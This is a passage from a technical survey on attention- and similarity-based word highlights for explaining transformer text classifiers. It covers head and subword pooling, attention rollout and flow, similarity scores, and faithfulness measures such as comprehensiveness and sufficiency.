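Škrlj and colleagues tried the tool on a BERT model that sorted BBC news stories into five topics with 96 per cent accuracy. In a passage classified as politics, the combined weights emphasised "development", "uk" and "poorer". In another, classified as business with politics a close second, "trillion" and "uk" had high weights in some heads. The words look plausible, but "uk" is a weak explanation for either label because it stood out in both passages. Škrlj and colleagues also noticed that only a few heads had high weights on any given token.

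The AttViz paper compares the tool with three others and shows that the same weights can be displayed in different ways. BertViz draws the connections between pairs of tokens for individual heads and layers, and leaves the user to combine them. The neat-vision tool colours a text with user-supplied weights and displays the class probabilities next to it. A script in the NCRF++ toolkit also colours text, but without an interactive display. AttViz was the only one of the four with a view that combines the heads.

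### Special tokens and split words

The sentence "the plot is unwatchable" shows the effect of the next two steps in a simplified model with one layer and two heads. The table gives the [CLS] row of each head's attention matrix, and ## marks a piece that continues the previous one.

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
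| is | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| un | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| ##watch | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| ##able | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| [SEP] | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Here [SEP] is BERT's separator. When we average the heads, the three pieces of "unwatchable" add up to 0.29, compared with 0.17 for "plot". If we instead take the mean of the pieces (about 0.10) or their maximum (0.11), "plot" becomes the top word. With head 1 alone, "plot" scores higher whether we sum or average the pieces, and with head 2 alone, "unwatchable" does. So a highlight of this sentence can emphasise the subject of the review or the verdict on it, depending on which heads we use and how we combine the pieces, and a reader normally can't see either choice.

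The sum measures how much of the [CLS] mixture came from the word's pieces. It preserves the total weight, but it favours words with many pieces. If all eight tokens had the same weight, 0.125, "unwatchable" would get 0.375, three times as much as "plot". BERT mostly splits rare words, so summing systematically makes rare words darker. The mean removes this advantage but can give a long word a low score if one piece has most of the word's weight. AttViz avoids the choice by displaying the pieces separately.

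To pool a whole attention matrix rather than a single row, we add the columns for a word's pieces and then average the rows for those pieces. Adding the columns collects all the weight the word receives, and averaging the rows keeps every row summing to 1.

The separator has the largest weight in the example, 0.40. Large weights on markers are common in practice and often don't reflect a large effect on the prediction, so it is usual to drop [CLS] and the separator before colouring. Without them, and with summed subwords, the scores are 0.02, 0.17, 0.02 and 0.29. Dividing by their total of 0.50 gives the final scores:

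| | the | plot | is | unwatchable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed pieces | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Averaged pieces | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

After renormalising, the scores no longer show how much attention the markers received. In this example, "unwatchable" received 29 per cent of the attention, but a reader who sees its score of 0.58 might conclude that it received more than half. If the four words had shared only 5 per cent of the attention in the same proportions, "unwatchable" would have received about 3 per cent, and the final scores would have been identical.

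### From scores to colours

Attention weights usually need rescaling before they are visible as highlights. In a 200-word review, an even distribution gives each word a weight of 0.005. A word with a weight of 0.02 has four times that, but it would still look almost white on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

A common solution is min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest score and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest:

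$$s'_t = \frac{s_t - \min_u s_u}{\max_u s_u - \min_u s_u}.$$

This always produces one fully dark word and one white word, however close the original scores were. Four words with scores of 0.24, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The attention was almost even, but the highlighting makes the second word look far more important than the others and the first look irrelevant.

Dividing by the largest score instead gives 0.92, 1, 0.96 and 0.96, and all four words look dark. This shows more accurately that the weights are nearly equal, although each word's colour still depends on the largest score in the text. If the separator is still in the list, its large weight makes every real word paler. With either method, the same shade can represent very different weights in two texts, so comparing colours between texts is unreliable.

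Multiplying each weight by the number of words avoids both problems, because a score of 1 then always means an even share. The four scores become 0.96, 1.04, 1 and 1. On a colour scale with fixed limits, such as 0 to 5, they would look nearly identical, while the word with four times its even share in the long review would stand out.

### Attention rollout

The steps so far treat a weight in a late layer as if it applied to the word at that position. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods that combine the layers to trace the weights back to the input words. Both methods also try to account for the residual connections.

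The simpler method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another. To find how much of input word a reaches [CLS], it multiplies the weights along every path from a to [CLS] and adds up the results. Matrix multiplication does this for all paths at once. If A_ℓ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, rollout computes

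$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad R_\ell = \hat{A}_\ell R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I.$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, and the factor ½ makes each row sum to 1 again. The word scores are the [CLS] row of R for the last layer.

A model with two layers and three tokens, [CLS], a and b, is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the first layer has the attention rows (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for [CLS], (0, 0.2, 0.8) for a and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for b. In the second layer we need only the [CLS] row, (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Adding the identity matrix and halving gives

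$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{[CLS] row of } \hat{A}_2 = (0.55,\ 0.35,\ 0.10).$$

The rollout score of a is 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.38. The score of b is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.29, and the remaining 0.33 goes to [CLS] itself. In the second layer's raw weights, a was 3.5 times as high as b (0.7 against 0.2), but its rollout score is only 1.3 times as high. Almost half of b's score, 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, comes through position a, whose vector contained a good deal of b after the first layer.

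The result depends heavily on the identity matrix. Without it, multiplying the two attention matrices gives 0.22 for a and 0.76 for b. Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute half each, and in this example b overtakes a once attention's share exceeds 62.5 per cent. Summing twelve heads instead of averaging them, then adding one identity matrix, would therefore put b first, because attention would make up 12 of 13 parts, or about 92 per cent.

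In a real model, the share depends on the sizes of the vectors that the two routes deliver, so it varies between layers, positions and texts instead of staying at one half. Abnar and Zuidema derive their formula by writing the next layer's vectors as V + AV, where V holds the current ones. This leaves out the learned matrices that produce the value vectors and the head outputs, the feed-forward networks, and normalisation. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because of these simplifications.

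*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) similarly limits the word "influence" to what the rollout matrix encodes, and does not use it to describe exactly how the model's vectors change from layer to layer.

Repeated multiplication can also make the rows of R more similar. Each entry in R is a weighted average of the entries in the same column one layer below, so the difference between the largest and smallest entry in a column can never grow. In the example, column b ranges from 0.1 to 0.95 after the first layer, and later layers cannot widen that range. In a deep model, the [CLS] row may become almost the same as the row for any other token. The scores within a row can still differ, and Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout patterns became more distinct in higher layers while raw attention became nearly uniform.

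Rollout also needs an adjustment for models that read from left to right, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose such a model has two layers and three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it. The rollout scores at the last token are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The first token scores higher than the second only because more positions can attend to it. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before applying either of their methods.

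*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out another limit, that rollout isn't specific to a class. For a topic classifier, the highlights for "politics" and "sport" would be identical on the same text.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. For each input word, it computes the largest amount that could flow between that word and the final [CLS] position without exceeding any capacity. The strength of a single path is its smallest weight, not the product of its weights. Paths that share a connection must also share its capacity, so a maximum-flow algorithm has to find the best division.

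In the two-layer example, the three paths to any one input token don't overlap, so no capacity has to be divided among them. For token a, the path through [CLS] has capacities 0.55 and 0.3, so it can carry 0.3. The path through a can carry 0.35 and the path through b can carry 0.05, for a total of 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.55 for b, and 0.55 for [CLS].

The flow scores add up to 1.80, not 1, because the method handles each input word separately and can reuse the same capacity for the next. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.31 for [CLS], 0.39 for a and 0.31 for b. [CLS] and b now have equal scores, which they did not under rollout. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's observation that flow spreads its scores over a set of important words, while rollout focuses more sharply on fewer of them.

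Flow also requires much more computation than rollout. For n tokens and d layers, Abnar and Zuidema give computation that grows with d·n² for rollout and with d²·n⁴ for flow. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, these expressions equal about 3 million and 10 trillion. The actual number of operations depends on the implementation, but the difference is large enough to make rollout more practical for long texts.

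### How well rollout and flow work

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on predicting whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, a task with a fairly clear right answer. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They trained a transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads, which reached 96 per cent accuracy. They compared the attention scores with input gradients and with a form of leave-one-out that replaces each token with an unknown-word marker. They repeated the gradient comparison on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 data set).

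The table gives the average rank correlation with each measure, where 1 means the same order of tokens and 0 means no relation. The rollout and flow figures are for the last layer.

| Task | Compared with | Raw attention, first layer | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | Replacing tokens | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number | Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
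| Film-review sentiment | Gradients | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, rollout and flow both clearly improve on raw attention in the last layer. But raw attention in the first layer does almost as well as rollout, without any multiplication. Only flow has a noticeable advantage over first-layer attention, and only when compared with gradients. The correlations vary a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.2 or more in every case.

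The sentiment result is more relevant to text classification but much less encouraging. All the correlations are close to zero, and the differences between methods are small compared with the variation across the 100 sentences tested.

Neely and colleagues later used rollout on DistilBERT with the same film-review data and compared it with five other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. The average rank correlations, on a different measure, were between 0.05 and 0.14, and between 0.13 and 0.25 on longer IMDB reviews. The other methods often agreed poorly with one another too, so we can't conclude from these results that rollout was wrong. But multiplying the layers together is not enough to make attention agree closely with other measures of word importance.

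In one example from Abnar and Zuidema's study, the model correctly predicted a singular verb in a sentence about an "article" on large "systems". Rollout and flow both gave high scores to the subject, "article", but also to "systems", the plural noun that could have misled the model. A high score can therefore mark a word that made the prediction less likely or had no effect on it.

### Getting the weights out of the software

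All of these calculations require the attention weights, which modern software often doesn't keep. The next layer uses only the weighted sum of the value vectors. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute that sum in small blocks and never store the full attention matrix. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, storing the matrix creates a memory bottleneck that slows the model down.

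The number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. For 512 tokens, the 144 matrices of the smaller BERT contain about 38 million weights, which take up 151 megabytes at four bytes each. A model of the same shape that accepted 8,192 tokens would need nearly 39 gigabytes to store the weights for one text of that length.

The attention weights a user gets depend on the library and its settings. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the *MultiheadAttention* module returns the weights by default. According to its documentation, it averages them over the heads first. Unless the user changes that setting, it determines the first choice in the table at the start of this section. The recommended setting for the best speed turns the weights off, so the module returns none.

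Hugging Face's Transformers library, which supplies many of the BERT models in use, defaults to PyTorch's fast attention function, which can't return attention weights. If a user requests the weights, the library issues a warning and switches to slower code that stores the matrix, according to Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, a change that brought the function to BERT. Weights can also be missing because of a bug. Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* fixed one in version 5 of the library that stopped CLIP, a model for images and text, from returning its weights.

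The slower code isn't necessarily a serious obstacle. *VisConf* (2026) measured the slowdown for a model with 3 billion parameters that answers questions about images. With 8 or 16 candidate answers per question, extracting the weights took about as long as running FlashAttention without them. With 32 candidates, it took 1.18 times as long.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes storing every attention map as too demanding for robots that have to react in real time. Its method leaves the fast code running, saves the vectors entering the attention step, and recomputes the weights for one head in one layer. A text highlight based on the [CLS] row could use the same approach, since it needs only one row of weights per head.

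Column means could need even less memory if the software supported them, because they require only one total per token and head, not the whole matrix. According to *Learning how to Forget* (2026), these totals take up less space than the output of the attention step, but no known fast implementation returns them. The paper supplies extra code to compute them.

Recomputing the attention weights can leave them with no gradient. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* when they tried a method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient on a detector of AI-generated images. The software returned attention weights, but it had computed them on a separate path from the one that produced the prediction. Changing the returned weights could not affect the output, so they had no gradient in any of the 24 layers, and the method produced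 a blank map for every image.

A blank map makes the fault obvious. A plain attention highlight would have looked normal, and it might have been correct, since weights recomputed from the same queries and keys should match the ones the model used, apart from rounding. A mismatch in the inputs or the mask, which controls the positions a token can attend to, would be harder to notice. A reader can check for one by multiplying the returned weights by the value vectors and comparing the result with the head's actual output. This check is not enough for methods that need gradients. Kuturin and colleagues say a proper fix would have to capture the weights inside the attention step, where the model uses them.

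## What do similarity scores measure when they are used to highlight words?

Some highlights colour words by a similarity score instead of an attention weight. The score may be the query-key score that a transformer computes before softmax, the cosine between a token's final vector and another vector, or a share of the output of a model that compares texts. All of these start from a dot product, but they measure different things.

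### Query-key scores before softmax

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a class. Query-key scores can be negative, which makes it tempting to read a negative score as evidence against the predicted label. Softmax rules this reading out. If we add the same constant c to every score in a row, the attention weights stay the same:

$$\frac{e^{s_t + c}}{\sum_u e^{s_u + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_t}}{e^c \sum_u e^{s_u}} = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}} .$$

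In "dull but charming", the [CLS] row had scores of 0 for [CLS], 1 for "dull", 0 for "but", 2 for "charming" and 1 for the separator. Subtracting 3 from each makes them all negative, but softmax still gives "charming" a weight of 0.50 and "dull" 0.18. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points out that most software makes such a shift. It subtracts the largest score from every score to avoid overflow, which leaves none above zero.

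Trained models also contain an arbitrary shift of this kind. Many transformers add a learned constant vector, the key bias, to every key. The query's dot product with this vector shifts its scores for all tokens by the same amount. In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) replaced the key biases of a trained sentiment classifier with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy stayed at 96.44 per cent. Doing the same to the query biases lowered accuracy to 70 per cent, and doing it to the value biases lowered accuracy to 49 per cent.

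Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states in a theorem. "Charming" scores 1 more than "dull", so it gets e¹ ≈ 2.72 times the weight. Subtracting the row's mean, 0.8, would remove the arbitrary constant, but a score's sign would then show only whether its token gets relatively high or low attention. "Dull" would score +0.2 and "but" −0.8, although in the earlier example "dull" counts against the positive label and "but" has no effect on it.

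The shift also limits how we can combine raw scores. Each row has its own query, so the key bias shifts each row by a different amount. Word rankings based on the [CLS] row or on column means stay the same, because every word's score changes equally. Rankings based on the [CLS] column, the diagonal or column maxima can change even though the model's predictions do not. Whether highlights made from raw scores do well in faithfulness tests has to be measured separately.

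### Cosine similarity with the [CLS] vector

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A highlight can colour each word by the cosine similarity between its final vector and the final [CLS] vector. This assumes that [CLS] most resembles the words that shaped it.

The theory has a gap because a [CLS] classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector and discards the other tokens' final vectors. The last layer computes the [CLS] vector from the previous layer's vectors, so replacing the final vector of "charming" with random numbers would change its cosine with [CLS] but not the label. Value vectors, by contrast, do enter the [CLS] vector. Like attention rollout, the cosine isn't specific to a class.

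Each final vector also mixes information from several words. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) notes that this mixing makes the original tokens harder to recover, and suggests that fine-tuning turns BERT's last layer into something like a task-specific classifier. A high cosine similarity may therefore mean that two positions ended up with similar mixtures, whatever words they started with.

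### SIDU for transformers

The most developed method based on token-to-[CLS] similarity is an adaptation of SIDU (Similarity Difference and Uniqueness). SIDU began as a method for image classifiers, and *SIDU-TXT* (2024) extended it to text. Parola, Jahromi and colleagues adapted it to BERT and RoBERTa in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*.

Their better version ranks the tokens by cosine with [CLS] and builds a series of masks. The first mask keeps only the top token, and each later one lowers the threshold and keeps more, until the last keeps them all. For each mask, the method runs the classifier again with the other tokens' embeddings set to zero, or with the attention to them set to zero in every head and layer. If P is the original prediction score for the class and P_i the score under mask i, the mask's weight is

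$$W_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert P - P_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \cdot \sum_j \lVert P_i - P_j\rVert .$$

The first factor, the similarity difference, is large when the masked text gives nearly the same prediction as the full text. So the "similarity" in the method's name is between predictions, not vectors. The constant σ sets how strict the comparison is. The second factor, uniqueness, is large when the mask's prediction differs from those of the other masks. To score a token, the method takes the K masks with the largest weights, adds up the weights of those that keep the token, and divides by K.

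Suppose "charming" has the highest cosine, then "dull", then "but". The classifier gives the positive class 0.95 for "charming" alone, 0.60 for "dull" and "charming", and 0.65 for the full text. With σ = 0.25, the three masks have weights of 0.32, 0.39 and 0.35. Averaging over all three gives final scores of 0.35 for "charming", 0.25 for "dull" and 0.12 for "but". "Dull" is therefore shaded fairly dark, even though adding it lowered the positive score from 0.95 to 0.60.

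In these formulas, every mask that keeps a token also keeps all the tokens with higher cosines, and no weight is negative, so a token can never score higher than one with a higher cosine. The cosines alone determine the order of the words, and the extra runs of the classifier affect only how much darker one word is than the next.

Parola and colleagues also tried masks based on persistent homology, a technique for finding clusters that remain stable as a threshold changes. This method converts each token's cosine with [CLS] into an angle, links tokens with similar angles, and drops tokens that remain isolated. It can therefore link two words whose vectors point in very different directions if their angles to [CLS] are similar, and drop the word closest to [CLS] if no other word has a similar angle.

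To test the highlights, they compared the average score of words that human annotators had marked as relevant with the average score of the rest. The results for BERT on film reviews include SHAP, which, like LIME, scores words by repeatedly masking parts of the text:

| Method | Words marked relevant | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIDU with homology masks | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| SIDU with cosine masks | 0.735 | 0.341 |
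| SHAP | 0.583 | 0.030 |
| LIME | 0.312 | 0.011 |

The homology masks do not separate the two groups. The cosine masks do, but they also colour many words that the annotators left unmarked. Parola and colleagues see an advantage in the longer highlighted passages, which look more like human explanations than the isolated words from SHAP and LIME. But in their own results on film reviews and Canadian refugee decisions, SHAP separated the groups better than the cosine masks did, with a larger gap between the two averages in 12 of 14 comparisons.

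All of these comparisons concern plausibility. Parola and colleagues did not test whether the highlighted words were the ones the classifier depended on.

### Vectors that all point the same way

Cosines between contextual vectors are often high even for unrelated words, because the vectors lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found an average cosine of about 0.6 between randomly chosen words in layers 2 to 8, and almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's vectors also grow more alike from layer to layer, but they are less alike than GPT-2's, according to *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021). The seriousness of the problem is disputed, because some conclusions depend on fragile ways of measuring it, as *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes.

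Highlights can mislead when their colours come from small differences between large numbers. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0.98, almost entirely because they share the 10. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), changes the cosine to −1. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) likewise subtracts the mean vector before computing cosines. This helps only partly, because the result depends on which texts supply the mean, and other distortions can remain. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT vectors understate the similarity of frequent words, compared with human judgements.

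Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied linear models that learn one vector for each user and one for each item, such as a film, and predict from the dot product of the two. Under one common way of training, we can multiply a component of every item vector by some number and divide the same component of every user vector by it. This leaves the dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged, but it changes the cosines between items. For example, the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first component of both makes the cosine 0.8, while tripling the second instead makes it −0.8.

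Steck and colleagues found that a different way of training gave unique cosines, but they leave open whether these best measure similarity in meaning. They proved their results only for linear models and expect similar or worse problems in deep models.

The same argument works exactly for a [CLS] classifier. BERT's last normalisation step multiplies each component by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. If we double both for one component and halve the matching column of the output matrix W, every label score stays the same, but that component now counts for more in every token-to-[CLS] cosine. Training settles on one scale, so the cosines aren't random, but the same predictions can come with different cosines and therefore different highlights.

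### Recent methods based on token vectors

Two methods from 2026 score words using token vectors and are less closely connected to a classifier than SIDU is. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a way to see how language models prioritise the words of a prompt. Its core calculation uses GloVe, a fixed list of vectors in which a word has the same vector in every text. The method adds up the vectors of the words in the prompt, removes one word at a time, and measures how much the direction and length of the sum change. A third score compares the word's vector with the sum, component by component.

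None of these steps runs the classifier that the highlight is supposed to explain, so two classifiers that gave a review opposite labels would get the same highlight.

The paper's worked example also can't come from its own formulas. In a seven-word sentence, five words have direction scores above 0.5, so removing any one of them would make the sum point the other way. Each of the five would have to contribute more than the whole sum along the sum's direction, and the scores of the other two words rule out their cancelling the excess.

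Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, rank tokens by the length of their vectors in BERT's eighth layer. The ranking uses no similarity score and no class. They conclude that the layer gives meaningful words longer vectors, but the differences are small. In "Who is the president of France?", the question mark ranks second, with a length of 21.05, between "president" at 21.08 and "France" at 20.99. In a similar question about Canada, the vector for "of" is only 0.02 shorter than the vector for "Canada".

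*Contrast-CAT* reports that features irrelevant to the class can also distort word scores computed from a classifier's internal vectors. It tries to filter those features out by contrasting the vectors with others.

### When the model's output is a similarity

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, and applications compare texts by the cosine of their vectors. Here the similarity is the output to be explained. For one common design we can divide it exactly among the token positions. Suppose the document vector d is the mean of n final token vectors h_i, and q is the vector it is compared with. Then

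$$\cos(d, q) = \frac{d \cdot q}{|d|\,|q|} = \frac{1}{|d|\,|q|}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\right)\cdot q = \sum_i \frac{h_i \cdot q}{n\,|d|\,|q|} .$$

Each term is one position's contribution, and it can be negative. Suppose that, leaving out the special tokens, the final vectors are (−1, 2) for "dull", (1, 0) for "but" and (3, 1) for "charming", and that q is (1, 0). The mean is (1, 1), and its cosine with q is 0.71. The three words contribute −0.24, 0.24 and 0.71, in that order, which add up to 0.71.

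Highlighting each token by its own cosine with q would instead give "but" 1.00, "charming" 0.95 and "dull" −0.45. "But" comes first because its vector points in exactly the same direction as q, although it contributes only a third as much as "charming", whose vector is longer. The correct highlight uses the dot product because the mean depends on the lengths of the token vectors as well as their directions.

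If q represents a class, such as the encoded phrase "a positive review", and the classifier chooses the class with the highest cosine, this sum explains one class's score. It doesn't explain the score of a [CLS] classifier, which doesn't use the other h_i in its prediction. Even with mean pooling, the sum is exact for positions but not for words, because earlier attention steps have mixed information from other words into each h_i. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that last-layer vectors are technically no longer bound to the tokens at their positions, and that matching words by these vectors can be deceptive.

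### Attribution to pairs of words

When q comes from a second text, a word's contribution depends on that text. "Coffee" may raise the similarity to a text about cafés and lower the similarity to a text about cars. If q is also a mean of m token vectors g_j, the cosine is a sum over token pairs, and each pair contributes h_i · g_j / (nm|d||q|). This formula only covers the final vectors, so tracing the contributions back to the words themselves requires more than the formula.

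BiLRP, which Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced for images, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from an output and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. BiLRP does this separately for every component m of the two text vectors. If r_im is the share of component m that goes to word i in the first text, and r′_jm the share that goes to word j in the second, the pair receives

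$$R_{ij} = \sum_m r_{im}\, r'_{jm} .$$

If the shares of each vector component add up to that component, the pair scores add up to the dot product of the two text vectors. Eberle and colleagues proved this for a simple type of network without biases. For transformers, *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, so the result doesn't explain why the weights took the values they did. Biases also leave a small gap between the sum of the pair scores and the dot product.

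They tested BiLRP on a BERT-based model they had trained to count the nouns that two sentences share, so the correct word pairs were known to be the matching nouns. The pair scores from BiLRP had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs, compared with 0.67 for scores computed directly from the token vectors, which mostly matched identical words whether or not they were nouns. BiLRP needs 2 × 768 backward passes for each pair of sentences, which took about two minutes on the graphics processor they used.

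Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients to two texts. Their method follows a path from a neutral baseline to each text, averages how each component of the text vector responds along the way, and combines the two averages into a matrix of word pairs. With enough steps along the path, the entries of this matrix add up to the similarity score. The exact version requires subtracting the baseline's vector from every text vector, replacing the cosine with a dot product and fine-tuning the model again. In their best model, these changes lowered the rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 87.6 to 85.9 on a 100-point scale.

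Their results show that a sum over final vectors can miss a word's negative contribution. When they divided the score among pairs of final vectors, 95 per cent of the contributions were positive. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence, but its final vector didn't show this. One step earlier, at the eleventh layer, 38 per cent of the contributions were negative, and attributions to intermediate layers gave "poorly" a negative score. Tracing the score back to the words themselves was harder. In the same model, the calculation for the earliest layers had not converged after 2,500 steps, so the clearest results still concern vectors that mix several words.

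A pair matrix also doesn't reduce easily to a highlight. Adding up each word's row keeps the total correct, but a word with +0.3 in one pair and −0.3 in another would then look irrelevant. Showing only the strongest pairs is also risky, because their sum can be far from the full score. Möller and colleagues found that the top 5 per cent of pairs added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points.

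### Multiplying or averaging attention and similarity

A highlight could combine an attention weight with a similarity score, but the two have different scales. Attention weights sum to 1, so in a long text most of them are tiny, while cosines between contextual vectors can all be close to 1. In that case, averaging the two scores nearly reproduces the ranking by cosine, and multiplying them nearly reproduces the ranking by attention. For example, suppose word A in a 200-word review has an attention weight of 0.020 and a cosine of 0.85, and word B has 0.005 and 0.90. The averages are 0.435 for A and 0.453 for B, so B ranks first even though A has four times the attention. The products are 0.0170 for A and 0.0045 for B, so A ranks first.

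Rescaling attention weights and cosine similarities to between 0 and 1 would give them the same range, but each word's score would then depend on the most extreme words in the text. When a cosine is negative, multiplying it by the attention weight gives words with more attention a more negative score, even if they don't count against the class.

VISTA multiplies three scores. The direction and length scores stay between 0 and 1, but the third can reach 15 or more. In the paper's worked example, "natural" gets a product of 1.06, which it calls moderate, although elsewhere it describes scores above 0.5 as high.

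The product of attention weight and similarity has a defined meaning when it comes from the model's own formula. If an encoder forms its document vector as an attention-weighted sum, d = Σ α_i h_i, then position i adds exactly α_i (h_i · q) / (|d||q|) to the cosine between d and q. This requires the similarity to be the dot product and h_i to be the vector that the model weights. Replacing h_i · q with a cosine, or α_i with an average over other heads and layers, means the terms no longer sum to the model's cosine score.

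## How is faithfulness measured, and which ways of combining attention score best?

One transformer can produce hundreds of different attention highlights for the same text. To choose among them, researchers need to measure faithfulness, but they have no list of the words that a prediction depended on. They therefore alter the text and record how the classifier's output changes, or compare the highlight with words that people picked.

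### Removing the highlighted words, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven data sets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed two measures of faithfulness that are now standard. If f(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and r is the set of highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

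Here x∖r is the text without the highlighted words, and f(r) is the probability the classifier gives when it receives only those words. Good highlights have a high comprehensiveness score, which means the prediction depended on the highlighted words, and a low sufficiency score, which means those words alone were almost enough to produce it.

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" for "dull but charming" and its parts:

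| Words left in the text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| dull but charming | 0.65 |
| but charming | 0.90 |
| dull charming | 0.60 |
| dull but | 0.10 |
| charming | 0.95 |
| dull | 0.08 |
| but | 0.45 |

Highlighting "charming" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.65 − 0.95 = −0.30. The negative sufficiency means the classifier is more confident with this word alone than with the whole review. Highlighting "dull" gives −0.25 and 0.57, which is worse on both measures.

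Most highlights shade every word, so a test needs a cut-off to determine which words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues take as many of the darkest words as people marked on average in that data set. They also repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results to get the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

A third test removes words in order from darkest to palest highlight and counts how many removals it takes to change the predicted class. Fewer removals suggest a more faithful ranking. The [CLS] row from the earlier example ranks "charming" first, and removing that word alone makes the prediction negative. The diagonal of the same attention matrix ranks "dull" first, so it takes two removals. The count also depends on how confident the classifier was at the start, and the model must be run again after each removal.

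### Agreement with human rationales

When annotators have marked a rationale, we can score a highlight by its overlap with the words they marked. Precision (P) is the share of highlighted words that the annotators also marked, and recall (R) is the share of marked words that the highlight includes. Token F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). If the annotators marked only "charming" and the highlight contains "charming" and "dull", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

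The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) requires no single cut-off. It combines precision and recall at every threshold on the word scores into one number. It is 1 if every word the annotators marked scores higher than every unmarked word. For random scores, it is roughly the share of words that were marked.

These measures test plausibility, because they don't use the classifier once the highlight exists. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", a perfectly faithful highlight of that word would have an F1 of zero, since no annotator would mark it. A highlight of religious vocabulary would score well despite misrepresenting what the model relied on.

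DeYoung and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure can favour different methods. Their classifier for film reviews had one attention layer on top of BERT and a BiLSTM, so there were no heads or layers to combine:

| Word scores | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
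| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

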